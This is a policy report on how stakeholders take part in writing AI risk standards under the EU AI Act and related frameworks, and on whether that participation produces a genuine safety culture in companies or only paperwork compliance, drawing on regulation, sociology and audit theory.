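# Stakeholder input in drafting AI risk standards, and whether it leads to safety culture or superficial compliance

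## What AI risk standards are and what safety culture means

An AI risk standard is a written set of requirements or guidance for finding, reducing and reporting the risks from artificial intelligence. Formal standards bodies, governments and a few AI companies write these standards. Drafters often invite stakeholder input, meaning that companies, public officials, civil society groups, academics or people affected by AI contribute as committee members, commenters or voters. Civil society groups are organisations outside business and government, such as consumer groups, trade unions and rights groups.

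The organisers of stakeholder input hope for a standard that is technically sound and that companies accept and follow in earnest. But staff may produce every document the standard requires and still make decisions as they did before. How easily that happens depends partly on the kind of standard.

### Rules for products and rules for organisations

The simplest standards concern products. A standard for bicycle helmets might set the height from which a laboratory drops the helmet and the largest shock that may reach the head inside. The helmet passes or fails, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about the manufacturer.

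A management-system standard prescribes how an organisation runs its processes and keeps records, not how its product must perform. Under such a standard, the helmet maker would have to put a named person in charge of quality, log complaints and review its designs at set intervals. An auditor checks that the procedures exist and that the records match them. A firm could pass this audit and still sell a poor helmet, although this is presumably less common among well-organised firms.

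Much of the work on AI standards concerns how organisations are managed. The first standard written for the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems, including governance, life-cycle control and documentation. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but it was unsuitable because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, according to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers on standards for the Act.

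The mismatch is partly about whose risk counts. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, observed that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is about the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If a bank's credit-scoring software wrongly turns down three hundred people, the bank loses a little business and could rate the error as minor in a risk register built around its own objectives, but the applicants would rate it differently.

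The Joint Research Centre therefore wanted the European standards to look at products as well as organisations. It also conceded that no standard could set accuracy measures and thresholds for every risky AI system, or list the right human oversight for each. A standard can specify how a provider chooses a measure, tests against it and documents the result. Even a product-focused AI standard therefore leaves much to the company's judgement, so the company's good faith matters far more than it does with a drop test.

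### Four kinds of text

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The standards for the AI Act are being written by JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. EN 18286 was published in July 2026, and the rest were still in development in October.

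The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Independent chairs drafted it with stakeholder input, and it was published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they will manage severe risks, and to assigning responsibility for those risks within the company.

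Governments also publish voluntary frameworks. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it groups its guidance under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Finally, developers of the most capable AI models write frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites two early ones from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They typically tie safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Scholefield and colleagues add that the science of these tests is still immature and that the tests cannot certify that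 a model is safe. Companies can also change their own frameworks, although signatories to the Code of Practice now have an outside text to follow when writing theirs.

### Why drafting a standard amounts to making rules

Under the AI Act, systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications, are high-risk and must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify how accurate such software must be or on whose applications the provider should measure it. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of technical standards under the Act, describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract. EU product law has long worked this way. Legislators write the essential requirements, and industry experts fill in the detail in voluntary standards.

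Those voluntary standards get their force from the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40(1) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, anyone who follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof. If an authority thinks the method of a provider that followed the standard is not good enough, the authority has to show why. A provider may comply in some other way, but it then has to make the whole case itself, so most companies will probably prefer the standard.

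The experts who agree on a clause about choosing accuracy measures therefore decide, for most companies, what "appropriate" means, and so take over part of the legislator's job. In a formal standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, and the Joint Research Centre points out that a document made up of recommendations cannot support the presumption. A company that wants more discretion under a clause may be satisfied if "shall" is changed to "should".

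Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it. The presumption applies only after that citation is published. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, but it gained legal effect only on 14 October, when a Commission decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption is also limited to the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, so following it gives a provider no presumption that it meets the requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

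Providers may rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties, and the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but its legal effect is weaker because it carries no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so for now the Code is the main European text for developers of the largest models.

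### Which duties apply now

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left most of its other dates unchanged.

| Date of application | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
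| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content; enforcement of the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking |
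| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law, such as robot-assisted surgery |

The European Union set the two postponed dates in the amended Article 113, one for systems with a listed use and the other for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market before their date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

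The legislators explained in the preamble that standards and guidance were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance. Slow drafting therefore helped to delay the law before anyone had applied the standards.

Because of this timetable, a company that follows EN 18286 in December 2026 is preparing for a duty that does not yet bind it. Nobody has been able to observe companies working under binding high-risk requirements, so evidence on how they behave has to come from other industries, voluntary schemes and the developers of general-purpose models.

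### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The group expanded on the term in 1988 and devoted a whole report to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998). That report, *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), is usually called INSAG-4, after its series number.

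INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, safety comes before output when the two conflict, but attention is in proportion to the issue, so a plant need not stop for every minor fault. The IAEA has since widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, as the 2016 version in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows.

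The group divided safety culture into a framework, which is management's responsibility, and the response of staff working within it. Much of the framework can be documented, including a safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough money and trained people, and an internal unit that checks safety practices and reports to senior management. Other parts concern how managers behave. The group said that bonuses should not depend on output alone, and that managers should treat an error mainly as something to learn from. They should punish gross negligence, but not punish so readily that people hide their mistakes. The group wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate openly. One of its sample questions for judging a plant is whether staff follow procedures strictly "even when quicker methods are available".

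INSAG expected everyone in the industry to insist, "But this is what we do already". It answered that good practices are necessary but not sufficient "if applied mechanically". Because attitudes can't be observed directly, INSAG proposed looking for visible signs of them. It offered a long list of questions for self-examination and expressly did not want them used as a yes/no checklist. One of its examples is a plant that has delayed a restart for safety reasons. What managers tell staff who are worried about the delay shows whether safety comes first.

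INSAG also wanted regulators to set safety objectives openly, so that the companies they regulate could comment on the intent, and to write requirements that were clear without being too prescriptive. Input from industry was thus part of the idea of a good safety culture from early on. INSAG's passage on rule-making does not mention comments from the public.

All of this was the considered view of a group of nuclear experts, not a finding from a comparison of safe and unsafe plants, and the group admitted that there was no consensus on what the term meant. There is still no consensus. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several competing definitions, including "The way we do things around here". This report follows INSAG closely and uses safety culture to mean the shared values and habits in an organisation that give safety the priority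 its importance calls for, even when this requires sacrifices and nobody is checking. Safety climate is narrower and means what staff say in a survey, at one moment, about how safety is treated where they work.

The idea has since appeared in AI texts, including the Code of Practice, whose Measure 8.3 requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that measure and the two neighbouring ones, on allocating responsibilities and resources. It offers priorities for all three, but a detailed checklist only for allocating responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. Responsibilities suit a checklist because a company can show an inspector a chart of who is in charge of what. It is much less obvious what the company could show to prove that it has a healthy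 culture.

### One risk assessment, two companies

Imagine two companies that sell software for ranking job applicants. Both are three weeks from releasing a new version, and they file identical risk assessments. The assessments state that nobody has tested the software on applicants who have taken several years out of work, that it may rank them too low, and that a proper test would take six weeks.

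At the first company, the head of product reads the assessment, runs the test and tells an annoyed customer that the release will be late. At the second, staff put the assessment in the compliance folder, add the test to a list of future work and ship the software on schedule. An auditor who sees only the two files will give both companies the same mark.

The second company shows superficial compliance, because it met the letter of the standard, mainly through documents, without changing the decisions that affect risk. Its staff may not have lied, and the assessment may be excellent. Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice "decoupling". The first company's delay is a good sign but doesn't prove that it has a safety culture, since its managers may have feared a lawsuit or had another reason to wait. It would help to see what they do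 next time, when the customer is larger and no auditor is due.

### From input to risk

Stakeholder input can make AI safer through a standard only if the input changes the text, the text changes what companies do, and those changes reduce the risk. Each step can fail independently. A trade union's comments may have no effect on the final clauses. Staff may treat a strict clause as a form to fill in after the decision has been made. A company may also sincerely follow a procedure that does nothing about the real danger, in which case the fault lies in the text and a good safety culture in applying it will not fix the problem. Input might also affect companies directly, if those that helped write a standard are more willing to follow it, whatever it contains.

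Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between stakeholder input and harm. Committee records and interviews show who gives input and, in part, how it is used, while comparisons of successive drafts show whether the text changed. Statistical studies and experiments are better suited to examining how the text affects conduct, and sometimes harm. Accident inquiries start with a disaster and work back to the conduct and paperwork that preceded it. Culture surveys record what staff think of safety where they work, which is at best a partial view of conduct. Observation of AI companies concerns the industry in question, but it covers only a few years and relies largely on what the companies choose to publish. Almost no study follows a standard from the first comments on a draft to whether accidents happened afterwards.

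## Theories of why input should work and why it may not

Supporters make several arguments for stakeholder input, some that it improves the text of a standard and others that it makes companies more willing to follow it. These arguments rest on different premises, and input could have either effect without the other.

### Knowledge that drafters lack

A committee writing a clause on software that ranks job applicants needs to know how long a proper test takes, what data exist and how recruiters use the ranking. Developers can tell the committee about the tests and the data, and recruiters can tell it that they rarely read past the first twenty names. A rejected applicant may have noticed a fault everyone else missed.

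In a law review article on close relationships between regulators and industry, Reiss (2012) argues that companies can help regulators avoid unintended harm. For example, a committee might try to prevent discrimination by forbidding companies to keep data on career breaks. A developer could point out that nobody could then check whether hiring software marks people down for career breaks.

The argument holds only if contributors report what they know. A developer that could run a test in six weeks has a reason to say it needs six months, and the drafters may have nobody else to ask. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) treats policymakers' growing reliance on industry for information as a weakness that sophisticated interest groups can exploit. The need for knowledge is therefore a poor reason to fill a committee mostly with companies, and a better reason to include people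 who can correct them, such as academics who have run similar tests.

### Tripartism

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) works out in detail how opposed interests might check one another. It starts from a dilemma about inspectors and firms that meet year after year. They can learn to trust each other, so that the inspector overlooks trivial breaches and the firm spends its money where it reduces harm most. But the same familiarity makes it easier for the firm to win over or bribe the inspector. Agencies can guard against this by rotating inspectors or tying them to a rulebook, but this also makes useful cooperation harder.

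Ayres and Braithwaite took their basic model from the political scientist John Scholz, who imagined a firm that emits sulphur. In each box below, the first figure is the sulphur removed in a year and the second is the cost to the firm.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

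Regardless of what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. If they meet only once, they end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to meet again and care enough about the future, they can sustain the better result by each cooperating for as long as the other does.

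In this model, a captured regulator gives weight to the firm's interests as well as the public's. If each side ranks its four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), leniency towards an evading firm is worth 1 to an honest regulator and 4 to the firm, while strictness is worth 2 to both. A regulator that gives the firm's interests a weight of *a* values leniency at 1 + 3*a*. When *a* is above one third, this is more than the value of strictness, so the regulator stops punishing evasion. Some sympathy for the firm is still useful, because a regulator that ignored costs would be tempted to demand expensive extras from a firm that was already cooperating.

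Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, tripartism, adds a public interest group to the regulatory process. The group sees all the information the regulator has and joins its negotiations with the firm. It also has the same power to sue or prosecute, so it can bring a case itself if the regulator ignores evasion. A firm that wants to evade the rules unchallenged must therefore win over the regulator and every such group. With four groups that are as hard to persuade as the regulator, lobbying costs five times as much, but the gain from evasion is the same. Group leaders who give in to the firm also risk losing their position to a rival.

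The two authors designed tripartism for enforcing settled rules, and warned that its simplest version, with a single group, would be too narrow for making rules. They expect the firm to bargain for less than the law requires and the group for more, so that the outcome is close to what the law requires. But a committee deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means has no settled requirement to guide the bargaining, so a developer and a trade union that meet halfway may agree on a rule that is still too weak.

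Tripartism also fails, its proponents acknowledge, where the weaker party has no power and no information. They wanted the state to give such groups money for technical consultants as well as legal rights. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article version of their chapter, gives an example from standards work. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, then led by one of them, could fill seats on only about fifty standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew it might still turn up. The article presents this as real pressure, but notes that it conflicts with the view of Ross Cheit, who studied safety standards, that what matters is who actually takes part.

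Critics doubt that the groups would fill their intended role. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that collaboration between regulators and stakeholders works only under narrow conditions, including that the issue is local and the groups are willing to cooperate. A standard for the whole European Union is not a local issue, although the groups on a committee might still cooperate.

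### Fairness and authorship

People may obey a rule they dislike because they think its makers followed a fair procedure. The psychologist Tom Tyler, the best-known advocate of this idea, developed it largely by asking members of the public about the police and the courts. If the idea also holds for companies, stakeholder input could improve their conduct even when it doesn't change the standard.

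Ayres and Braithwaite point out that executives regularly comply with laws even when the penalties are too small and too unlikely to make compliance profitable. They add that some firms break a law because they disagree with it in principle, and may comply once a regulator persuades them that it is a good law. But a fair procedure is at most one way to persuade firms that a rule's content is good. Other firms break rules because they are disorganised, which a fair procedure won't fix.

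The person in the company who found the drafting procedure fair is probably a standards manager who attended the meetings. The engineers who decide whether to run a six-week test may never have heard of the committee.

A related argument is that people who helped to write a rule understand it and will defend it. Someone who has spent a year arguing over a clause can explain to colleagues why it is there. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that the AI industry will change only if companies accept the standards, and that companies are more likely to accept standards they actively help to set. But a company may also defend a clause because it describes what the company was already doing, and a company with a seat on the committee can help to write such a clause.

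Ayres and Braithwaite took authorship further in another proposal, enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules. The rules can suit the firm's circumstances, but the firm has to persuade a public body to ratify them. The state enforces the rules if the firm does not.

### Capture and vague wording

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in 1971, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). This can happen without corruption. Suppose a strict testing clause would cost five developers €10 million each and be worth €5 to each of 20 million job applicants. The applicants would gain €100 million in total, and the developers would lose €50 million. But hardly anyone would read a draft standard for €5, while each developer can afford to pay an expert to attend meetings for years.

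*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It counts AI tools among the prime examples. Ayres and Braithwaite mention that capture can also happen simply because regulators like to avoid conflict at work. A volunteer from a consumer group who meets the same twenty engineers every month might well want to avoid it too.

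Companies on a standards committee help write the rules, so they don't have to lobby someone else to shape them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping both standards and codes of practice, and relies on these instruments more heavily than earlier EU regulation did.

Even a balanced committee may settle on a weak text if it works by consensus, because it looks for wording that no important party will keep opposing. If a union wants tests on applicants with career breaks and a developer wants no named tests at all, both may accept a clause that requires "appropriate testing". The developer will then decide what is appropriate without the union. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in companies, predicts that overly vague regulation will very likely lead to deference to industry's own standards. It recommends that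 policymakers work with academics, civil society and industry to put specific standards into legislation.

Precise wording has a drawback, though. Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit easily becomes a target. If a standard sets a maximum score for racial bias and reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to stop just below the maximum. They prefer principles, with adaptable rules to put them into practice. A principle such as "test the software on the groups it is most likely to harm" can outlast several generations of software, but only if an outsider can judge whether the company has followed it.

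### How paperwork separates from work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations keep elaborate formal structures that have little to do with their daily work because society comes to regard certain departments, professions and procedures as the mark of a proper organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs myths, but didn't mean that the procedures were always useless.

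General procedures often fit particular cases badly and cost money, which creates conflict. An organisation that refuses to adopt them loses legitimacy. If it admits that they don't work, or promises to reform them, it discredits its current structure. Decoupling avoids these problems by having managers keep the formal structure, leave staff to sort out the real work informally, and avoid collecting figures that would expose the gap between the two. Meyer and Rowan's examples included hospitals that try to ignore information on how many patients they cure.

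Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, so this arrangement can work without anyone lying. Staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Inspection threatens the arrangement, so organisations keep it to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this and accept credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the results. Customers notice when a baker's bread is bad, but a developer may neglect a rare, severe risk for years without visible consequences. AI risk management therefore looks like a good candidate for decoupling. Researchers have since tested the theory statistically in other fields.

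The theory also implies that wide stakeholder input could encourage decoupling if it improves a standard's reputation without making practice easier to check. A standard approved by companies, unions and consumer groups is more legitimate than one that companies wrote alone, so a company gains more by being seen to adopt it. Meyer and Rowan didn't discuss standards committees, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They thought acting in good faith might serve an organisation better in the long run.

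### How companies' habits become the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how practice can also change the rule. When US law prohibited discrimination at work, employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and eventually among judges. A judge may infer from a grievance procedure that an employer treats its staff fairly, without asking what happened to the people who used it. Edelman and colleagues call this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to the law help to determine what it means. It produces symbolic compliance, in which having the right structure counts as obeying the law.

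The process could be quicker for AI. The employers Edelman studied had to wait for judges to accept their view, whereas the AI Act lets companies bring their existing procedures straight to the standards committee. If a harmonised standard includes these procedures and the Commission cites it, a company that follows them gains the presumption of conformity. The Commission's review before citation is the main opportunity to block a clause that only describes what companies already do.

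Existing practice is sometimes worth writing into law. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the US Uniform Commercial Code, in which Karl Llewellyn combined formal law with the best commercial practice. But merchants had used their practices for a long time and could see whether deals went well. Many AI risk procedures are only a few years old, and we have much less experience to show which of them reduce harm.

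### Audits, and whether people care

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that audits, which could expose a gap between documents and practice, often serve as rituals instead. When auditors can't easily judge the work itself, they check the organisation's own systems for checking it. Organisations then build systems that are easy to audit, and the audits reassure the public.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It argues that an audit creates accountability only if the audited organisation has to answer for the results. AI auditing may be too new to have settled rituals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that two thirds of the audits were concepts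 or proposals, and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argues that whether standards lead to safety culture or superficial compliance depends largely on whether the people being audited care about safety. Standards and audits help people who care to act on their concern, but become box-ticking for those who don't. Manheim and colleagues cite aviation and nuclear power as industries where a safety failure is also a business failure, so firms take note when an auditor finds a fault. Staff who see an audit as hostile or unnecessary may deceive the auditor or fix only the faults the auditor has pointed out.

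It is hard to see how a standard could create concern for safety if that concern has to come first, but Manheim and colleagues believe that each influences the other. They want auditors to survey employees about risk, check whether the company encourages people to report problems, and disclose serious faults even after the company has fixed them. This could make neglect visible and embarrassing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as something that managers can install like an operating system. Even in a good culture, where a junior employee may stop a launch without fear, she still has to decide to do it.

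### Dividing ten units of effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for an easily measured task can draw effort away from one that is harder to measure. A small example loosely based on their model, with invented numbers, makes Manheim's claim more precise.

Suppose a firm has 10 units of effort to divide between documents, *d*, and safe practice, *s*, and an auditor gives it a score of 3√*d* + √*s*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less to the score than the one before. Documents are multiplied by 3 because the auditor sees them much more easily than practice.

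A firm that cares only about its score will shift effort between documents and practice until an extra unit of either would add the same amount to the score. An extra unit of documents adds about 3/(2√*d*), and an extra unit of practice adds about 1/(2√*s*). These are equal when √*d* = 3√*s*, so *d* = 9*s*. With 10 units in all, the firm puts 9 into documents and 1 into practice, and scores 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, compared with 8.9 for an even split.

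Suppose a firm also values safe practice for its own sake, which adds 2√*s* to its goal. It then maximises 3√*d* + 3√*s*, so it divides its effort equally between the two tasks. An auditor can get the same split from an indifferent firm by weighting both tasks equally, for example with a score of 2√*d* + 2√*s*.

| Firm | Audit score | Documents | Practice | Result of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
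| Indifferent | 3√*d* + √*s* | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Values practice | 3√*d* + √*s* | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |
| Indifferent | 2√*d* + 2√*s* | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |

Under the first audit, the firm that does five times as much for safety gets the lower score, so a customer who chose suppliers by audit score would pick the firm that does less.

Greater willingness to comply doesn't change how the firm divides its effort. Suppose taking part in drafting makes the indifferent firm care twice as much about its score. It now maximises 6√*d* + 2√*s*, and the best split is still 9 to 1. If it also doubles its total effort, it puts 18 units into documents and 2 into practice. In this model, participation improves the division of effort only if it changes what the auditor scores or what the firm values. A union that persuades the committee to require one more document has probably changed neither.

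The example also complicates Manheim's claim that standards help people who already care. Without an audit, the firm that values practice would put all 10 units into it, so the badly weighted audit halves its safety work. This result is too harsh, because the example assumes that documents do nothing for safety. In reality, somebody who has to write down that nobody has tested the software on people with career breaks may go and test it. Equal weights are also easier to write into a formula than into an audit, because companies will learn to write good minutes if auditors judge practice by reading the minutes of safety meetings.

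### A board to keep audit standards up to date

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a standing body that would write and revise the standards for auditing AI. They want auditors to examine how a company is run, how it develops its systems and its safety culture, as well as the finished model. They compare the board to the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions arise.

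Stakeholders would contribute continuously, because a single consultation soon goes out of date when systems change every few months. The board would hear from developers, auditors, governments and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed. A housing charity that spotted a new kind of unfair rejection could raise it without waiting years for the next revision.

The proposal does not settle who would appoint the board's members. Manheim and colleagues leave the board's structure, funding and governance to a coalition that includes AI companies, auditors and public bodies. They don't name civil society groups as part of the coalition, although they complain that current standards work rarely represents people treated unjustly by algorithms. The coalition would choose the board's rules before any of the board's own safeguards existed. Because the plan depends on companies accepting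 it, companies could also refuse to join until they liked the rules.

Manheim and colleagues expect the board to work in the open, so that everyone can see its progress, but they do not claim that it would solve capture. The Tobin Project, an American research organisation, lists further defences against capture in government, including court review, media scrutiny and programmes that strengthen consumers' voice in regulation. Some of these might not apply to a private board unless a law imposed them.

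Tripartism would require more, because public interest groups would need a vote or at least a seat, access to the board's evidence, and a way to challenge its decisions. Giving them access to the evidence would be difficult. Manheim and colleagues also warn that a test loses its value once its contents become public and developers can train their models on it. A few members of these groups could see the tests under a confidentiality agreement, but they couldn't tell their own supporters why they had objected to a test.

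*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body with stronger powers, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It would accredit AI auditors, withdraw accreditation and fine auditors for serious violations. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would make it riskier for the first auditor to look only at documents. These powers would put pressure on auditors who are too lenient with their clients, but a captured oversight body could choose not to use its powers.

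*Tripartism* mentions two ways to choose public interest groups without leaving the choice to industry or officials. Political parties could state in their election programmes which groups they would recognise. Alternatively, each citizen could receive a voucher for public money to give to a group, and the groups that collect the most would win seats. Vouchers provide money as well as a mandate, so a group that wins a seat can pay someone to attend the meetings.

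## Who takes part, from committee records and interviews

A trade union can speak at most stages of drafting a European AI standard but can vote at hardly any. If a union wanted the risk management standard to require testing hiring software on applicants with career breaks, its proposal would have to get through seven steps, from the Commission's request to the citation in the Official Journal.

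### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a request under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It sent CEN and CENELEC its request on AI in May 2023 and an amended version in 2025. Before sending a request, it consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, so the union could ask the workers' organisation to press for a mention of recruitment. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the request on AI also obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups to take part.

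The Commission's choice of which standards bodies to ask also affects who takes part. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body. The Commission reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and experts usually join JTC 21 through one of them. To take part, a union would pay its national body a membership fee, join the "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work, and ask for a place in the national delegation. A company follows the same steps, but if it has branches in ten countries, it can do so in each of them.

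Experts in JTC 21's five working groups write the drafts. They speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and they work by consensus. The union's expert can propose her clause on career breaks and defend it for as long as the others are willing to discuss it. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, mainly to explain the Act and to warn the experts early if a draft is likely to be rejected.

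JTC 21 makes strategic decisions in its plenary meetings, where only the national delegations vote. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by their national mirror committee, even if their employer disagrees with it. If the union loses an argument in the working group, it can therefore try again in its mirror committee, if it has joined one.

A finished draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone may comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group for EN 18286, the quality management standard, agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and that the enquiry stayed open until 22 January 2026. The experts then normally work through the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result.

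The Commission assesses the adopted standard before citing it. It has often hired outside consultants to assess other standards, but for AI it relies on its own AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre. The officials use a checklist that CEN and CENELEC agreed with the Commission. For example, the wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to repeat the tests. A clause that required only "appropriate testing" would presumably be hard to square with either criterion. Another item is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This fits poorly with a management-system standard such as EN 18286, but the Act itself requires a quality management system.

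Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. The union cannot object itself, so it would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

| Step | Who may speak | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
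| Request | The four funded organisations, when the Commission consults them | Commission | The request |
| Naming of experts | Members of national standards bodies | National bodies | Member lists in a few countries |
| Drafting | Working-group experts, the funded organisations, Commission observers | Experts, by consensus | Newsletters and progress updates, but no minutes |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies, by vote | The draft |
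| Formal vote | National bodies | National bodies | The adopted standard, usually for sale |
| Assessment | Commission officials | Commission | Little before the decision |
| Citation | Member states and Parliament, if they object afterwards | Commission | The decision, and access to the standard |

The drafting stage is the least visible. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate in the work, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended meetings or whom those people work for. A committee member from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that the member could not even discuss who was on the committee.

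CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, also published a progress table in autumn 2024, which he called highly unusual for a committee. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials pointed out that anybody who wants to read the minutes can register with a national body and ask to take part, but a journalist who did so would be bound by the same confidentiality rules as other participants.

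### Four organisations with grants but no vote

The four funded organisations are called Annex III organisations, after the part of the 2012 regulation that sets their criteria. They may attend meetings and argue their case at European level but not vote. The European Commission told the Ombudsman the average size of their yearly grants, which cover their work on standards for all kinds of products, not only AI.

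| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

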